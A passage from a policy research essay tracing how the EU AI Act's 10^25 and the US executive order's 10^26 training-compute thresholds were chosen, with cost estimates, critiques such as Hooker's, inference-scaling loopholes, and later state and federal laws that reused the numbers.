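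Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* said that the criteria for a high-impact model were "not yet clear", although earlier drafts had used 10^25. The firm pointed out that this would be lower than the 10^26 threshold in the US order. Outside lawyers noticed the difference within days of the deal, so the negotiators can hardly have missed it.

### Did the EU want to cover existing models?

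The record best supports the view that negotiators lowered the threshold to cover models already on the market. Tudorache had said in October that any definition would include ChatGPT. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4, the strongest model behind ChatGPT, and 10^25 is the highest power of ten that includes it.

The November draft was also inconsistent. It defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the most advanced model on the market must have them. But the presumption of those capabilities began at 10^26, above every known model, so it would have covered none of the models that set the standard. A threshold of 10^25 roughly fits the definition.

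Under the November draft, a model with enough European business users could apparently be classed as carrying systemic risk whatever its training compute. The text did not say outright that either condition was sufficient, but it required developers to notify the Commission if a model met the compute condition *or* the market condition. GPT-4 would very likely have met a threshold of 10,000 business users, so the presidency could propose the American threshold of 10^26 and still expect to cover the best-known model.

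The December draft removed that route by moving the user test to an annex. A threshold of 10^26 would then have left the top tier empty until the Commission designated a model individually or someone trained one above that threshold. Cutting the threshold to 10^25 avoided this. This explanation is an inference from the two texts, and the drafters might have changed each provision for its own reasons, but it accounts for the timing better than the other explanations do.

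Google's paper may have contributed here, though not in the way Google hoped. It argued that user numbers were a poor criterion because they change over time, nobody knows them until after release, and the same model may run inside many applications. Those are good reasons to demote a user test, and the drafters did so. If they accepted this argument but rejected Google's argument about compute, then Google's lobbying made a lower compute threshold more necessary.

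Readers of the agreed text in December understood that it covered only a few existing models. AIPressRoom republished a report that "very few current models" would appear to meet the criterion. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Germany, thought the threshold was still too high. He wrote in a statement on 9 December that only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker 2023). His criticism is consistent with the negotiators having aimed to cover only the leading models. To cover every model with some potential for serious harm, they would have needed a much lower threshold, and probably a different measure.

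### Was the number a concession to Parliament?

If the Council entered the final trilogue with 10^26 and left with 10^25, it made a concession. Several other changes between the two drafts also favored Parliament. In November, the presidency had warned governments that it would "need to consider making some concessions" on delegated acts, which Parliament preferred, and the December draft includes them. The presidency had also asked whether governments could accept energy measurement in a future code of practice, and the December draft made it a duty in the law itself.

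The Council's side also gained something. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models no longer had to evaluate them, and the exemption for open models was welcome to companies like Mistral that released their model weights. The overall trade seems to have been lighter duties for most developers in return for heavier duties on the most powerful models and a lower threshold for counting as one.

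France, Germany and Italy could accept the concession because in 2023 their own developers were training models far smaller than GPT-4, so neither threshold would have put a European company in the top tier. The choice between the two thresholds mattered immediately to OpenAI and probably to Google. It would matter to Mistral only if the company grew a great deal and the Commission left the threshold unchanged.

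Euractiv reported that Paris, Berlin and Rome received the provisional agreement "coldly" and that EU countries informally tried to influence the text during the technical work that followed. The 10^25 threshold remained in the text. The three governments' main demand, that codes replace binding rules, was met only in part, as companies could use codes to show that they complied with those rules. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, described the codes as a complement to the legislation.

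No participant has described an exchange in which Parliament asked for 10^25 and the Council accepted it. The values in the rapporteurs' November criteria would help to settle whether this happened. For now, a bargain explains well why the Council was willing to move, but not why the negotiators moved to 10^25 in particular. The wish to cover GPT-4 explains that choice. The two explanations therefore fit together, since one side wanted existing models covered and got this through an exchange of concessions.

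### Did technical advisers propose 10^25?

Public advice from researchers, companies and campaigners is the weakest evidence for where 10^25 came from. Google opposed any compute threshold. RCG cited a paper that used 10^26. Hacker criticised 10^25 only after the deal, and he wanted a lower number. Shavit used 10^25 in a calculation about inspecting chips.

The negotiators must still have had some technical help, because choosing a number that would take in GPT-4 and leave out almost everything else required estimates of training compute. Hacker recommended a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, that showed which models exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI had published similar estimates since 2022. With such a list, a Commission official could have picked 10^25 quickly, without any theory of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

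So technical information probably made the choice possible, even if no adviser recommended it. The Commission staff who prepared the compromise texts are the most likely to know how the threshold was chosen. Their working papers would show whether they started from a list of models, a request by Parliament, or something else.

### What the EU took from the United States

The choice of compute as a measure did not depend on the American order. Google's paper shows that the negotiators were discussing FLOP thresholds in October, and Biden signed the order on 30 October. The order could still have helped those who favoured compute, since it showed that another large government had accepted it. But the 10^26 figure in the draft of 28 November almost certainly came from the United States, directly or through officials who knew the order.

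In the December draft, the drafters kept the American definition of a floating-point operation but dropped the American threshold of 10^26. They also added a recital on dangers that unnamed "international approaches" had identified, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. The US order required companies to report tests for several of the same dangers. A new phrase in the annex of criteria has the Commission consider the type of data a model handles, for example "biological sequences". The US order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained on such data, but the drafters adopted only the category.

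Neither European draft includes the US executive order's threshold for computing clusters, and unlike the order, neither counts integer operations.

The drafters seem to have taken a familiar legal presumption from the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 and put an American compute figure into it. That act presumes that a very large online platform is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds certain figures, including 10,000 business users in the EU. A company above them may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. The AI Act drafts use the same phrase and, in November, the same number of business users.

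The US order and the European text used 10^26 for different purposes, which helps explain why the European figure later changed. The US order used it to determine which companies had to send information to the government, and no existing model needed to qualify at once. In the European text, the figure had to identify models with capabilities equal to the best available, and it was poorly suited to that from the start.

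### Why a presumption suited the negotiators

A direct test of capability would have been closer to what the legislators cared about, but they couldn't write one because the standard tests did not exist and developers often learn what a model can do only after release. In Recital 111 of the Act, the legislators accept that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market or once other companies work with it.

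A presumption let negotiators keep capability as the legal standard and use compute until a better measure was available. The rule could work from the first day. Developers could contest the presumption and the Commission could designate smaller models, which addressed Google's complaints about compute, at least in principle.

The arrangement also gave each camp something it could defend. Parliament got binding duties for the strongest models, the three governments got codes of practice and a way for a national champion to contest its status, and the Commission got the job of keeping the threshold up to date.

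Negotiators also bargained over how the number could be changed. Under the November draft, the Commission would have used implementing acts, which a committee of member states votes on. The presidency told governments it preferred these because they gave member states more influence. Under the December draft, the Commission uses delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. This gave Parliament a say over any future increase, which may have made the exact figure easier to accept. Members of Parliament had suggested criteria that officials could update as the technology developed, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

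At a briefing for journalists right after the deal was done, Commission officials called 10^25 an initial threshold that the Commission could update and would in time combine with other benchmarks, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They did not present it as the point at which models become dangerous.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a law-journal article, objects that this kind of flexibility only postpones the decision. The legislators never said which risks they wanted to prevent, he argues, and a threshold that they derived from past models will always lag behind new ones. He compares it with EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets. Legislators set them so that small fish could escape, and scientists later concluded that removing the large fish harmed the stock. (Carey also describes FLOP as a measure per second, which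 is wrong but does not affect this argument.)

He is right that the 10^25 threshold does not reflect a finding about risk, but the negotiators used it to put the burden of proof on any developer above it. Without the presumption, the Commission would have had to establish each model's capabilities before imposing the stricter duties, and it did not yet have the tests to do so.

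## The arithmetic and administrative reasons for drawing a line at 10^26 or 10^25

Neither the American nor the European drafters left a calculation, but figures publicly available in 2023 narrow down what they could have had in mind. The most useful was Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI did not disclose, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-4 was the largest model then known, and by that estimate the US threshold was nearly five times its training compute and the EU threshold about half.

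### How uncertain the GPT-4 figure was

When a developer had published few details, Epoch AI allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction. For GPT-4, that gives a range from about 4 × 10^24, well short of the EU threshold, to just over 10^26, which would have crossed the American one. The negotiators in Brussels may well have believed that 10^25 covered GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have been certain.

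A threshold would have had to be near 4 × 10^24 to be certain to cover GPT-4, and slightly above 10^26 to be certain to exclude it. The lower figure is not far above the 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's older PaLM.

The thresholds were workable despite this uncertainty, because developers count their own compute, and OpenAI knew how many chips it had used and for how long. But the drafters could not have tuned their numbers, since public estimates were too imprecise to show whether 7 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 would work better than 10^25. Rounding to a power of ten therefore lost little precision.

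Using powers of ten also leaves few options. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) sorted models into those below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25 operations), at it (10^25 to 10^26) and above it (10^26 to 10^27). They interpreted the US threshold as targeting models above the frontier and the EU threshold as targeting models at or above it. Suppose officials wanted a threshold higher than every existing model. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which put 10^26 a little over a year ahead of GPT-4 and 10^27 nearly three years ahead. A reporting rule set at 10^27 would have produced no reports for most of a presidential term.

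Growth was slower than that. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 and no known model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release.

### What a training run at each line cost

In a short March 2024 post, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. He assumed that a developer would use Nvidia H100 chips with 8-bit numbers, reach 40% of their peak speed and pay $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then performs 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which brought the total to $104 million. The same calculation for 10^25 gave $10.4 million.

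In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already estimated that a 10^26 run would cost "nearly or more than $100 million", using public estimates of operations per dollar. The table lists these figures beside the cloud price that Lohn and Musser used in 2022. In the first two rows, the 10^25 figures are the 10^26 figures divided by ten.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | 10^25 | 10^26 |
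|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | Google's cloud price | $52 million | $520 million |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Public data on operations per dollar | About $10 million | Nearly or more than $100 million |
| Clark, March 2024, H100 chips | 8-bit numbers, $2 an hour, half added for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Clark, March 2024, older A100 chips | 16-bit numbers, $0.80 an hour, nothing added | $12 million | $119 million |
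| Heim and Koessler, 2024 | H100 at $1.80 an hour, final run only | $7 million | $70 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of seven, and number format alone can double a figure. A threshold in dollars would have been open to all these disputes about discounts and efficiency.

Still, 10^26 operations cost close to $100 million, and Anderljung and colleagues had presented the two figures together before Biden signed the order. An official who wanted to cover only companies able to spend that much on one training run would have reached the same exponent as one who started from GPT-4, though nobody involved has described reasoning this way.

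The choice between the two thresholds mattered little to universities but a lot to companies. Clark thought very few firms had spent $100 million on a single run but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral. He predicted the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. Philipp Hacker could think of only two to four models, but a year later Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20, which suggests Clark was right about the systems.

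### The lower line for biological models

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set its reporting threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Dividing GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 by 100 gives about 2 × 10^23, so the biological threshold was roughly half the compute one would expect a leading biological model to use. The EU's 10^25 is likewise about half of GPT-4's compute, while the order's general threshold of 10^26 is nearly five times it. By July 2024, one biological model's estimated compute exceeded the biological threshold, while no model had officially reached the general one.

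Many useful tools were trained with far less compute. Lohn and Musser report that AlphaFold trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips. If each chip performed about 10^14 operations a second, three weeks of training would take 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold.

The administrative case for a compute threshold is weak for biological models. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could pay. Heim and Koessler doubted that a threshold made sense for specialised biological tools, partly because so many groups could cross it and partly because researchers had not established scaling laws for such tools. Data quality seemed to matter much more than for language models. They thought the case might be better for large language models trained on biological data, though the evidence was thin there too.

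This threshold is also a power of ten, but an official who cared only about keeping the rule simple and the list of companies short would have left it out. Its inclusion suggests that someone worried about a particular danger and accepted a cruder measure that covers more companies to address it.

### Why a regulator would want a count of operations

The general threshold is much easier to explain on administrative grounds. A company can work out for itself, before training, whether the rule applies. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm the amount of compute from its own records without seeing the model's design or data. A regulator checking a benchmark score would need access to the model.

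They also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but cutting training compute produces a weaker model unless a better algorithm or better data makes up the difference.

The order used the Defense Production Act to demand information, which made a crude measure more acceptable because a company that reported unnecessarily lost little. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that crude proxies should trigger light duties that officials can reverse, while heavier duties should depend on better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that compute is too far removed from risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

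Heim and Koessler also say that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Yet the US attached a reporting duty to 10^26, while the EU attached stricter duties of evaluation, risk mitigation and security to 10^25. Heim and Koessler judge the EU's arrangement mostly acceptable because a developer can contest the presumption and codes of practice can adjust the duties to test results. The wish to cover models already on sale better explains the EU's lower threshold, since the strictness of its duties would call for a higher one.

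One passage in "Frontier AI Regulation" may be closer to the reasoning behind 10^26 than the appendix that contains the number. The paper reports that some of its authors would have preferred to define frontier AI without reference to danger, for example as models trained with more compute than any system already deployed. That September, RAND's Jeff Alstott described his threshold to the Senate in much the same way.

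State Senator Scott Wiener, defending a Californian bill that copied the 10^26 threshold, also presented it as a way to leave out known models. In a 2024 letter quoted by ABC News, he said that it spared many models from safety testing when the evidence so far showed that they could not do critical harm. He made this defence after the figure had been chosen, but it is coherent. He was claiming that models under the threshold had passed their tests, not that those above it would be dangerous.

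### Earlier limits on computers and chips

In the 1990s, the US Commerce Department already required licences to export computers above a certain speed to some countries, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 in 1996. Officials had raised it to 190,000 by early 2002 because ordinary commercial machines kept reaching the old limits. Anyone who knew this history had reason to make the order's 10^26 threshold provisional.

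The Biden administration's chip rules of October 2022 are a closer precedent. Commerce multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and controlled chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. Officials could read the A100's specifications, and they set the limit just below its score. When the same administration set its training-compute threshold a year later, it had only a loose estimate for GPT-4, and it chose a power of ten, 10^26 operations.

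Those chip rules may also explain the undefined "bit operations" in Jason Matheny's April 2023 testimony. They count operations multiplied by bits, and Matheny had worked in the White House while Buchanan's team was preparing them. If he borrowed the unit, his example was already close to 10^26 ordinary operations.

Anyone with a sample of a chip can test its fixed top speed, but training compute is a total that exists mainly in a company's own records. The order's separate limit on computing clusters is a limit on speed, so it follows the export rules more closely than 10^26 does. Nvidia soon responded to the exact limit in the chip rules by offering Chinese buyers a version of the A100 with slower links between chips, which the rules did not cover.

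Blue and Shankar (2024), in *Cloud Wars*, made that objection to the order itself. They called 10^26 arbitrary and warned that hostile actors can learn from an exact figure what to stay below. They compared the threshold to the rule that makes American banks report transactions above $10,000, where research has found that 95 to 98% of the alerts from compliance programmes are false. The analogy is only partly convincing. Banks file so many useless reports because ordinary customers often move $10,000, whereas nobody was known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations. A criminal can also easily split a cash deposit in two, while halving a training run usually produces a worse model.

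The 10^25 threshold lacks the kind of visible basis that some other numerical filters have. As an example of such a filter, Heim and Koessler point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the EU's population.

### Hooker's objection and the reply to it

The best-known criticism of the thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024. Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote that none of the policies had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a smaller or larger number. She also argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so any fixed threshold would soon be at the wrong level. "Frontier AI Regulation" lists Hooker among its 24 authors, but it states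 that being listed does not mean endorsing the whole paper.

As evidence, she noted that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but that these problems appear in models far below either threshold. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. And small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion.

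The last of these is weaker than it looks, because Hooker counted parameters there and the laws count operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute as training one with 176 billion if the smaller model processes 22 times as much text. Some small models do well because their developers trained them for much longer. Better data and better algorithms also explain part of the gain, and that part does weaken the case for a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, 30 months of improvements are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, which is the difference between the American and European thresholds.

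Hooker proposed a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of newly released models, combined with an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommended dynamic thresholds and a clear method of counting operations. A moving threshold would keep up with progress better than a fixed 10^26. But if it depended on what other companies released that year, a developer could not know before training whether its model would exceed the threshold. Basing it on the previous year's models would solve this, though the threshold would then lag somewhat behind new releases.

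Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant challenges but misjudged what the thresholds were for. They said that compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, they agreed, citing Hooker, that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still thought it good enough for an initial filter to pick out the few models worth examining. In their view, tests of those models should then determine what the developers have to do.

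This is a good defense of the choice of compute. Hooker's examples show that some models below a threshold cause harm, but that is a serious problem only if regulators treat every model below it as safe. The EU has other rules for such models, and the order's reporting duty was never presented as covering all of AI.

The reply gives much less support for the choice of value. Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about how risky models are at different levels of compute. They say a regulator should pick 10^25 only if it has concluded that models like GPT-4 need oversight, and 10^26 only if it has concluded that no current model has worrying abilities. Neither the order nor the Act records such a conclusion, so Hooker was right on the narrow point that no one had justified the numbers.

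Other critics objected to the idea of a limit rather than to the number. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if it took a model of 10^26 operations to "cure cancer", ABC News reported. The order would only have required the model's developer to report to the Commerce Department.

### Inference and the newer loopholes

In the summer of 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that they expected improvements made after pre-training to remain limited. They estimated that known improvements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and thought such methods were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. That September, OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation on each question (inference compute).

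In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) saw this as a threat to the whole approach. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, could perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 if given 10,000 times more inference compute. He suggested that OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while technically staying under that threshold.

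Ord also noted the main limitation, which is that many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of extra inference, and the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. He considered a two-part threshold that would cover models above 10^26 and models above about 10^24 that were trained to use heavy inference. That would close part of the gap but lose much of the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

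Pistillo and Villalobos also recommended that regulators adjust their compute counts for techniques that reduce the need for training compute. They estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by about a factor of 100, and that reusing an existing model can cut it by up to a factor of ten. Either saving could cover the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds. They still called the thresholds a simple and clean, if imprecise, solution.

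Another response would be to lower the thresholds, but *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns using small models with that needed for ordinary business and academic work. The compute for one biomedical research experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so limits low enough to stop the campaigns would obstruct a great deal of legitimate work. The paper discusses controls on access to compute, which are harsher than a duty to report, but the same overlap would make any very low threshold poor at separating harmful uses from legitimate ones.

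Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some scholars favour well-designed thresholds, some oppose them altogether, and others would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends them for registration duties, where a false alarm does little harm, and suggests that they may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is closer to Hooker's view, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) notes that existing thresholds attach no duty to inference, but keeps them as a useful pre-screen for models at the training stage.

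As a result, the defence of compute thresholds has narrowed, and few of these writers would now let a compute figure decide much by itself. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face made a similar point in 2024, telling ABC News that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before Biden's order but was already starting to become obsolete. His view is consistent with the measure having been a sensible choice in 2023, when pre-training accounted for most of what set the best models apart.

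### Convenience, the measure and the power of ten

Policymakers must have had reasons besides convenience for choosing compute, because other measures were just as convenient. A developer knows a model's parameter count before training, and an auditor can confirm it in minutes. The dollar cost of training is also available in advance, though it depends on what a company pays for chips.

Officials needed a measure that could sort models before training, which ruled out capability tests and user numbers. Research on scaling, above all the Chinchilla result, gave them a reason to choose compute over parameter count from the measures that remained.

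Convenience explains why the thresholds are powers of ten, but little else about their values. The only power of ten that would exclude every existing model and still be reached by the next generation was 10^26, while the only one that would include GPT-4 and as little else as possible was 10^25. Whether to include GPT-4 was a policy question, which the Americans and Europeans answered differently.

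This also makes the matching numbers weaker evidence that the groups influenced one another. Matheny, Anderljung's group and the White House staff could all consult the same estimate for GPT-4, and all wanted a figure above existing models. If each rounded to a power of ten, they would have arrived at 10^26 without speaking to one another.

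## What later laws and regulators did with the two numbers

American officials and legislators put 10^26 into six more measures between 2024 and 2026, and the EU's 10^25 has not changed since December 2023. How later measures treat the numbers is indirect evidence of where the numbers came from. Lawmakers who copy a figure without a new argument probably find it familiar and easy to apply, while officials who recalculate it or defend it on new grounds probably have technical advice. Most of the later American measures look like copies. The main exception is a January 2025 export rule, in which officials gave their own reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26.

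| Measure | Compute test | Second test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting rule, proposed September 2024 | Training run above 10^26 | None for models | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind it |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Above 10^26 | Training cost of at least $100 million | Governor vetoed it |
| Commerce Department "diffusion" rule, January 2025 | Above 10^26, unpublished weights only | More capable than the best openly published model | Commerce announced its rescission two days before companies had to comply |
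| California SB 53, 2025 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million as amended; law firms differ | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Above 10^26, fine-tuning included | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
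| Federal order, June 2026 | None; a classified test of cyber ability | None | Voluntary framework |

### Commerce kept the number and rewrote the details

The 2023 executive order set interim thresholds and asked the Commerce Department to replace them with its own technical conditions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The rule would have required companies to report quarterly on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days.

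The bureau took 10^26 from the order without giving a reason for it, but it changed the test for computing clusters. It raised the networking-speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data centre. It also told companies to calculate a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which excludes the gain from a technique for skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed. For training runs, it specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have halved a company's total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have fallen below the threshold.

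Clearly, people who understood the hardware worked on this text. They may have considered 10^26 and agreed with it, or they may have had no better figure. The bureau invited comments on the thresholds, so it had not settled the question.

It came closest to a justification in the part of the notice about small businesses, where it made a common administrative argument for a high threshold. It estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It cited Epoch AI's list of large models for the second claim.

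The bureau expected companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, had quoted a chief executive who put it at one employee-day a year. Even the higher figure would have been a tiny expense beside a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

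### Did any company report a run above 10^26?

President Trump revoked President Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Senator Mark Warner recalled in The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but Trump signed that one three days later. Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months. Commerce had not finalized the quarterly reporting rule, so no company ever filed a report under it.

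Companies had reported at least once, however. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so it is not public whether any company reported a training run above 10^26 operations.

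At least one developer may have owed such a report. In September 2024 ABC News reported that no publicly available model met the threshold but that some companies had probably started building one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast based on Epoch AI's data, reported two such models by April 2025. Training at that scale takes months, so their developers had probably planned the runs, and may have finished them, while Biden's order still applied. A survey from January 2024 could have picked up these runs only if the plans were already firm enough to mention. Commerce could have surveyed developers again, but the draft rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

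The order provided very little evidence about how well the 10^26 threshold worked. The threshold may have been meant to give the government a view of the next generation of models, but the order ended just as those models arrived.

### A new argument for an old number

A week before Trump took office, the same bureau used 10^26 in a much stricter rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would normally have refused a licence for destinations outside a group of the United States and 18 partners, though companies based within the group could have used an exemption if they met security conditions.

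This time the bureau defended both choices. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and cited research showing that performance depends largely on parameters, data and compute. It acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether to spend extra compute on a larger model or on more data, the question that the Chinchilla experiment had addressed. But it wrote that there was general agreement that, for a given architecture, more compute went with better performance. It promised to consider better measures as they became available.

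It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. Controlling models below that level would achieve nothing, because they were already on servers around the world and foreign developers could supply similar ones. But those models had "shown concerning capabilities", and technical experts across the government agreed that the next generation would make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

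The first part is a real argument that nobody had made in 2023, and it especially suits export controls because a government cannot usefully withhold what its rivals already have. It rules out 10^25 but does not single out 10^26. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so a threshold of 6 or 8 × 10^25 would also have been just above it. In the second part, the bureau used the number to define the next generation, describing it as "those trained on" 10^26 operations. An independent derivation would have started from the dangerous abilities and worked out how much compute they require.

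The bureau did calculate the chip limits in the same rule. It capped how much computing power an approved company outside the partner group could install in one country, and it scored chips by speed times bits per operation, as in its 2022 chip rules. The cap began at 633 million points in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824 points, so the caps equal almost exactly 40,000 and 320,000 H100s. The bureau wrote that it had studied the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast they would grow, then set each cap about a year behind that growth.

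The caps also show how soon officials expected 10^26 runs to become common. At 30% of peak speed, 40,000 H100s would complete a 10^26 run in a little over three months, and 320,000 would need 12 days. So the bureau thought a cluster one generation behind the leaders could already train a model at the threshold, but it kept the threshold.

The bureau's rule allowed the effective threshold to rise above 10^26 as open models improved, without a new rule. A closed model was exempt if it took less compute to train than a developer would need to match the best openly published model on common benchmarks. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were available to judge this. Anderljung and colleagues had described a similar exemption in "Frontier AI Regulation", for models weaker than one already shown to be safe. The bureau based its exemption on availability instead of safety, reasoning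 that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

People who adapted open models also got an allowance of 2 × 10^25 operations of added training, or 25% of the model's total, whichever was higher. The fixed figure alone is about equal to Epoch AI's estimate of the total compute used to train GPT-4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced these requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said they would have stifled American innovation. That objection concerns the rule's burden and has little to do with where the compute threshold was set. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that a formal notice and a replacement rule were still to come, with no date for either.

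### California adds money to the test

California's legislature had meanwhile put the 10^26 threshold in an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and added a second condition that the model cost at least $100 million to build. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, defended the threshold, already familiar from Biden's order, as a way to leave out existing models. Like the order's drafters, he treated it as temporary.

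The pairing of 10^26 with $100 million may come from the research literature, since "Frontier AI Regulation" used the same two figures together in 2023. A legislator could also have arrived at $100 million by estimating the cost of 10^26 operations.

At the prices Jack Clark of Anthropic assumed in March 2024, a successful run of 10^26 operations cost $69 million, and $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. A model between those amounts would have met the bill's compute condition but not its cost condition, unless failed attempts and other expenses made up the difference. The cost condition therefore raised the real threshold slightly from the start, and would have raised it further every year as computing got cheaper.

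Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting to compute as a measure, so changing the threshold would not have addressed his concern.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same 10^26 threshold but lighter requirements. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions before training and exposed them to lawsuits. Newsom's change of position fits the argument Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made in 2024 that a crude measure is more acceptable when the duties attached to it are light.

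SB 53 also replaced the test of model cost with one of company revenue. Any developer above 10^26 has some duties, but the heavier ones apply to "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million. This makes the compute figure matter less, since a start-up that crosses 10^26 has much lighter duties than Google. It may also have made the exact figure seem less worth arguing about. From 2027, the law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

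### New York and Illinois copy California

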